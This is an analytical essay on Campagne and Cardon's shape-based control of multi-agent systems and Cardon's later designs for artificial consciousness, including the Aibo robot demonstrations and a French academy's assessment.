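The analysis agent's access to the population count makes the result hard to interpret. With that number, a designer could write a two-line rule, without a histogram or learning, that changes every agent's eagerness in one direction when there are more than 60 agents and in the other when there are fewer than 40. Campagne and colleagues compared their method only with an uncontrolled system, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the shapes contributed anything beyond the count.

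Using the count during training is reasonable, since the analysis agent needs some way to tell good shapes from bad. The method would be most useful where the quantity of interest is hard to measure, because the system could learn from it for a while and then rely on shapes alone. In this experiment, however, the count also determines when to intervene, so a stronger test would have hidden it after training.

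Another simple alternative is to find good settings before the run. Klein, Bourjot and Chevrier (2006), in *Approche expérimentale pour la compréhension des systèmes multi-agents réactifs*, did this kind of work on a similar population of simulated sheep, which graze, lose energy, give birth and die, but do not fight. They ran the simulation at selected settings and built a model that predicts the population from four parameters, including how fast the grass grows and how much energy a sheep needs to give birth. Within a narrow range of settings, the model predicted the average population with a relative error of 2.9%. Over wider ranges, most of their first results were unusable.

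A designer with such a model could choose settings for a population of about 50 and leave the system alone. Control during the run should work better when something unexpected happens, such as a sudden fall in the energy supply. Campagne and colleagues do not report any such disturbance, so they did not test the method where its advantage would have been clearest.

Later work shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Klein, Bourjot and Chevrier (2009), in *Contribution to the Control of a MAS's Global Behaviour*, simulated pedestrians in a circular corridor, who form lines when they walk the same way and blocks when they obstruct one another. The controller could change the pedestrians' parameters up to 50 times to produce a chosen number of lines and blocks. The table gives the share of simulations that reached the target, with the best result for the learned control.

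| Method | One block, two lines | No block, two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 68.7% | 23% |
| Best fixed setting, alternated with random ones | 89% | 48% |
| Control learned by trial and error | 94.2% | 66.6% |

On the first problem, random changes succeeded in more than two-thirds of simulations, and the learned control was only about five points ahead of the fixed setting. Klein and colleagues' method would have looked far more impressive on that problem than it was if they had reported only the 94.2%. The 85% for the shape-based method is given without any comparison figures of this kind.

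Klein and colleagues also criticized the shape-based method, calling its control "purely heuristic". They wrote that someone has to tell the system what to do in each state, and that Campagne and colleagues offer no general way to work this out, especially where the link between actions and overall behavior is hard to determine. This criticism is largely fair, because although the analysis agent learned which histograms to aim for, people decided that agents should change their eagerness and how they should change it in response to a recommendation. Those choices are easy to guess for a population of fighting agents, but making them may be most of the problem in a system of several thousand agents with many interacting variables. Klein and colleagues also picked the states and actions for their own controller by hand, and listed this as a difficulty.

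The experiment also used only fifty agents, while the method is intended for massive systems with thousands. A larger population could make the histogram easier to read, because each agent would have less influence on it and random fluctuations would matter less. An aspectual vector with more variables is a bigger obstacle. If each variable is divided into ten intervals, a joint histogram of six variables has a million cells, and several thousand agents would leave nearly all of them empty. The system would need another kind of shape, along with new ways to compare shapes and turn them back into behavior.

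Campagne's doctoral thesis, *Systèmes multi-agents et morphologie*, followed at Paris 6 in 2005. Klein and colleagues cited it in 2006, but only for the point that a set of parameters and initial conditions can produce a striking collective pattern. In their later criticism, they refer to the workshop paper and a companion paper that Campagne, Cardon and their co-authors presented in August 2004, not to the thesis. They mention no test of the method on a larger population in either study.

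## How the agent organization became a design for artificial consciousness

Cardon was already designing an artificial consciousness while the crisis-management system was unfinished. His 91-page report of February 1998, *Les systèmes adaptatifs à architecture d'agents dynamiques*, treated consciousness as an organization that generates thoughts by emergence, with the brain and nervous system as its reference. It then described a symbolic model of some features of consciousness and a system of self-organizing agents to implement the model.

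Cardon's crisis system already had most of the parts he needed to design an artificial mind. Its aspectual agents built up a picture of a situation, its morphology agents picked out the main features, and its decisional agents were meant to change the picture from within. He mainly had to replace the emergency services' messages with bodily sensations and give the system desires.

The book *Conscience artificielle et systèmes adaptatifs* followed in 1999. A second book, *Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* ("Modeling and designing a thinking machine"), came out in 2003 and again in 2004. Campagne and colleagues took the term "aspectual" from the second book and referred readers to it for a fuller description of their three organizations, so the method they tested came from a design for a thinking machine.

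A working group of the Académie des technologies, a French public body that advises on technology, described that book in *Vers une technologie de la conscience ?* (Académie des technologies, 2013). By its account, Cardon assumes that artificial thought is computable and requires a physical body interacting with its surroundings. For the second assumption, he relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who held that an organism can think only if it constantly feels emotions about its own physical state.

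In the group's summary, the aspectual and morphological agents influence each other until the whole reaches a stable condition, which is a "state of thought". This is close to the 1998 definition of emergence, in which something registers that an arrangement of agents has settled. Core consciousness is the system's perception of itself apprehending the world, and extended consciousness places that self in time. The group admired the book's scope but found it sometimes lacked justification. They were generally convinced that Cardon's components would be enough, but less convinced that each was necessary. Even the first judgment was generous, since nobody had assembled the components to test it.

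The table matches the parts of the earlier systems with those of the later designs by what they do.

| Crisis and control systems | Consciousness designs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' messages and opinions | Sensor data and the state of the body | Replaced |
| Aspectual agents | Agents that combine into a representation | Kept, later renamed |
| Morphology agents | Geometric description of the representation | Kept |
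| Analysis and decisional agents | Modulation component, regulation agents | Renamed and extended |
| The designer's guideline | Tendencies, desires and intents | Replaced |
| Stored plans and past events | Memory of the system's own actions | Extended |
| None | Minimal self, sensation of thinking | Added |

### A robot that represents its own activity

In a 2006 article on artificial consciousness and emotions, Cardon divided a robot's control system into two parts. One part uses symbols and concepts to build a representation of the robot moving through its environment. The other represents that construction as changing geometric shapes. Both parts consist of agents, and the shapes control the agent organization, as in the earlier work.

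The robot also perceives its own body through morphology. If one leg of a robot dog jams in Cardon's design, the agents connected with that leg would presumably behave differently and change the shape of the organization, and the robot would register the jam as a change in its overall condition. A conventional controller might instead report a fault in one motor. A fault that affects balance, movement and energy use at once might be easier to notice from this overall change than from a list of separate readings.

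The two-part design also restores the meaning that Campagne and colleagues had left out of their shapes. A robot with a symbolic part could connect a new shape with "leg" or "fall". But it would have to learn which shapes go with which concepts, and the population experiment doesn't show whether it could, because the agents in that experiment represented only their own energy and behavior.

In the same period, *Towards an Emotional Decision-Making* (Camus and Cardon, 2006) proposed a "restricted emotion" to help a machine make rapid decisions in a hostile environment while controlling many entities. The system observes its agents through morphology, generates the emotion from what it observes, and uses it to form a plan of action. One aim was to reduce the human role in control. This kind of emotion is a way of setting priorities quickly, and it can be useful whether or not the machine feels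 anything.

### From sensing to memory

*Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes* (Cardon and Itmi, 2016), also published in English as *New Autonomous Systems*, extends the design to any machine with many electronic and mechanical components. A layer of software treats all these components as the machine's body and controls them without outside direction. Cardon and Itmi call the result a "proto-self".

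Suppose such a machine is inspecting a damaged building and its sensors detect tapping behind a wall. The software also takes in the state of the machine's body, such as a stuck arm. The machine then needs an intent to direct it toward the tapping rather than the cracks in the ceiling. Its attention depends on its current concern, an idea that Cardon and Lesage had already used in 1998.

The intent guides a group of "conception agents". Many small agents become active and aggregate, each contributing an element of meaning such as "knocking", "person" or "wall". The aggregate is the machine's current representation, which here might be "someone could be trapped there". It draws on what the machine knows and what it senses, and the machine can examine it further to fill in detail.

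A tendency influences which representations come next, so the machine produces a continuing stream of related ones. In the example, the machine might have one tendency to help people and another to protect itself. A central modulation component supervises the choice of intents, so it would affect whether the machine keeps attending to the tapping or turns to its stuck arm. Cardon and Itmi describe how tendencies become active, develop and branch within a "minimal self".

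The machine stores its plans of action and evaluates them to improve. It learns how to react to typical cases and adds new cases by itself, although one of its algorithms improves case recognition with the designer's help. This need not contradict the aim of autonomy, since a designer can help train a machine and then leave it alone.

The origin of the tendencies is a bigger problem. If designers supply them, the machine starts from the kind of fixed list of motives that Cardon and Lesage had criticized, no matter how the tendencies later branch.

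Cardon and Itmi also claim that such systems inherently communicate with one another and would tend to unite into a very large metasystem. They leave the scientific community to decide whether to build the systems and make them available to society, and they hope the uses will be strictly ethical.

### Regulation agents

Cardon's 2018 book, *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Beyond artificial intelligence"), begins with a model of the human mind whose architecture comes from Freud. The model contains "regulators" and aggregates of neurons, which Cardon unifies using morphology. He then designs an artificial psychic system made of agents, in which regulation agents provide the self-control.

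Regulation agents have much the same job as the analysis agents of 2004. But unlike the population experiment, a system that chooses its own aims has no target number to check against. Its regulation agents would have to assess both whether an aim is worth keeping and whether the system is achieving it. If they were wrong about the aim, their assessment of progress toward it could be worthless.

Cardon's artificial design could work even if his account of the human mind is wrong, because an engineer can use regulation agents whether or not brains contain anything like them. But a machine that ran well with regulation agents would not show that human thought depends on regulators.

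### What the programmers built

Three claims about this work are easily confused: that the architecture can be programmed, that it would behave with intentions of its own, and that it would be conscious. The first has the strongest evidence, though much of that evidence is assurances. Cardon called his system "effectivement implémentable" (actually implementable) in 1998, and Cardon and Itmi said much the same of their models in 2016. In *Perspectives and Ethics of the Autonomous Artificial Thinking Systems*, Colloc (2020) used Cardon's psychic system, as published in 2011, as his example of a conscious multi-agent system that sets its own goals. He wrote that building such systems "is now possible" but reported no test of one.

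The working group at the Académie des technologies found no technological barrier either, but it noted that Cardon's model had stayed "sur le papier" (on paper). That criticism is fair for the complete model but too harsh for the robot work, in which programmers had got a smaller version running several years earlier.

Camus's 2007 thesis was on a generic self-adaptive system for controlling robots or software entities. Demonstrations from 2006 and 2007 show a system of this kind connected to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In February 2006 the system had more than a thousand agents, each with seven threads (parallel strands of computation). Its eleven-megabyte ontology included people, objects, verbs, colors and emotions. The software ran on a laptop because it was too demanding to run inside the robot.

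The robot could recognize a ball, a bone, a battery, the color pink and two people, Alain and Mickaël, with a recognition rate of 90%. As its sensors supplied data, groups of agents emerged in a window that the developers called the focal point, or the robot's "thought". In the first fourteen seconds of one video, "ball", "bone" and "sympathy" appeared there. The ball and the bone were in front of the robot. "Sympathy" came from stored links between those objects and a person the robot had liked. The developers called these links the robot's experience.

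By November 2007 the developers had added part of HTML to the ontology, and the software generated a simple web page. This is modest evidence that the machinery was independent of any one subject, as Cardon's group had wanted from the start. The developers also had to supply new agents and links, and they wrote that more complex pages would need further work on the ontology.

Developers could therefore program agents that combine into a changing focus and use it to direct a robot, but they had not programmed the whole design. In July 2006, for example, the software still handled emotions at the level of individual agents. The developers planned to represent an emotion as a periodic movement of whole groups of agents, with the frequency of the movement showing how intense the emotion is. They kept their detailed results private, so outsiders could not check how much the shapes contributed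 to the robot's behavior.

### Whether the robot had its own intentions

The July 2006 demonstration comes closest to testing this. The robot's goal was to play with a ball or a bone. In one video it tried to play ball with Alain and succeeded. In another, with emotions such as sorrow, joy and love active, it stopped trying to play and lost track of its goals.

The developers explained that pleasure was more active than dissatisfaction because it had more links with the surroundings. They list seven things linked with pleasure (ball, cushion, cover, bone, play, pink and Alain) but only four with dissatisfaction (work, generator, fatigue and Alain), and the robot recognized four items from the first list and one from the second. A much simpler program, in which each recognized object activates the words linked to it, would also have favored pleasure. The demonstration shows that emotions in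 the ontology could alter behavior, but it gives little reason to think that the robot formed an intention of its own.

In an experiment in December 2007, the robot's aim was to play with Alain. The developers changed the parameters of the word "work" while the system was running, and the robot's aim suddenly changed to working. This showed, as they had intended, that they could modify the system in real time. It is also evidence against the robot having independent intentions, but it isn't decisive. A surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain can also change what the patient wants, and nobody concludes from this that the patient never had intentions.

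The October 2006 experiment is similarly limited as evidence about systems that unite. The developers connected two Aibos by Wi-Fi and started to merge their agent organizations. They describe three possible outcomes: one robot leads and the other follows, the two form a new common organization, or they have too little in common and stay separate. Because the developers started the merger, the experiment showed that the robots' software could combine, but not that the robots had any tendency to seek each other out.

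A better test would let a robot act for a long time without changes to its links, then look for a lasting aim that the designers had not supplied. It would also need a comparison with an ordinary program that had the same sensors and links between words. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a surprising choice came from Cardon's architecture or just from a large table of associations.

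### Whether it would be conscious

The working group combined Cardon's model with two others, CARAMEL and CAIA, rather than assessing it alone for consciousness. CARAMEL, by the language-processing specialist Gérard Sabah, links automatic processes to a level that can reason about its own actions. CAIA, by the computer scientist Jacques Pitrat, is a problem-solving program that uses knowledge about its own knowledge.

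In the combined model, Cardon's agents first turn sensor data into emotions and thoughts, from which the machine forms feelings and immediate goals. The machine also has longer-term goals that come from "values", which for a machine are basic needs such as energy. CARAMEL's attention processes then determine whether a thought goes to CARAMEL's self-observing processes or to Pitrat's problem-solving rules. The CARAMEL and Pitrat models therefore do much of the examining and problem solving.

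The group compared the combined model with five requirements for minimal consciousness proposed by Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall. It expected the model to meet two of them fully, by representing its environment and by having emotional states that evaluate its plans. It expected only partial success with selective attention, imagination and the use of imagination to plan. The group admitted that these expectations rested more on intuition than on proof. It had also limited its subject to functions such as self-observation, so meeting all five requirements would not have shown whether the machine felt anything.

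The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had compared consciousness to a computer's operating system, which manages many processes and has a model of itself. The group objected that operating systems had been in use for fifty years without any sign of consciousness. The same objection applies to Cardon's organization. It observes itself in a richer way, through shapes that change as it acts, and that difference may matter, but then his case depends on explaining why this kind of self-observation would produce experience when simpler kinds do not.

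Sabah co-chaired the working group, one of the three models was his, and he had handled Cardon's 2006 article for the journal that published it. He nevertheless described the synthesis as "toute théorique" (entirely theoretical) in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (Sabah, 2022). He also listed a fourth French researcher, Anceau, among those whose work the synthesis combined, though the study merged only three models.

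The study ends its discussion of validation by suggesting that only the machine itself could affirm that it was conscious, because conscious experience is subjective. But such a statement from a machine built to Cardon and Itmi's plan would be weak evidence of consciousness. Their design includes an algorithm for expressing a sense of self, so the machine could report having a self whether or not it experienced one.
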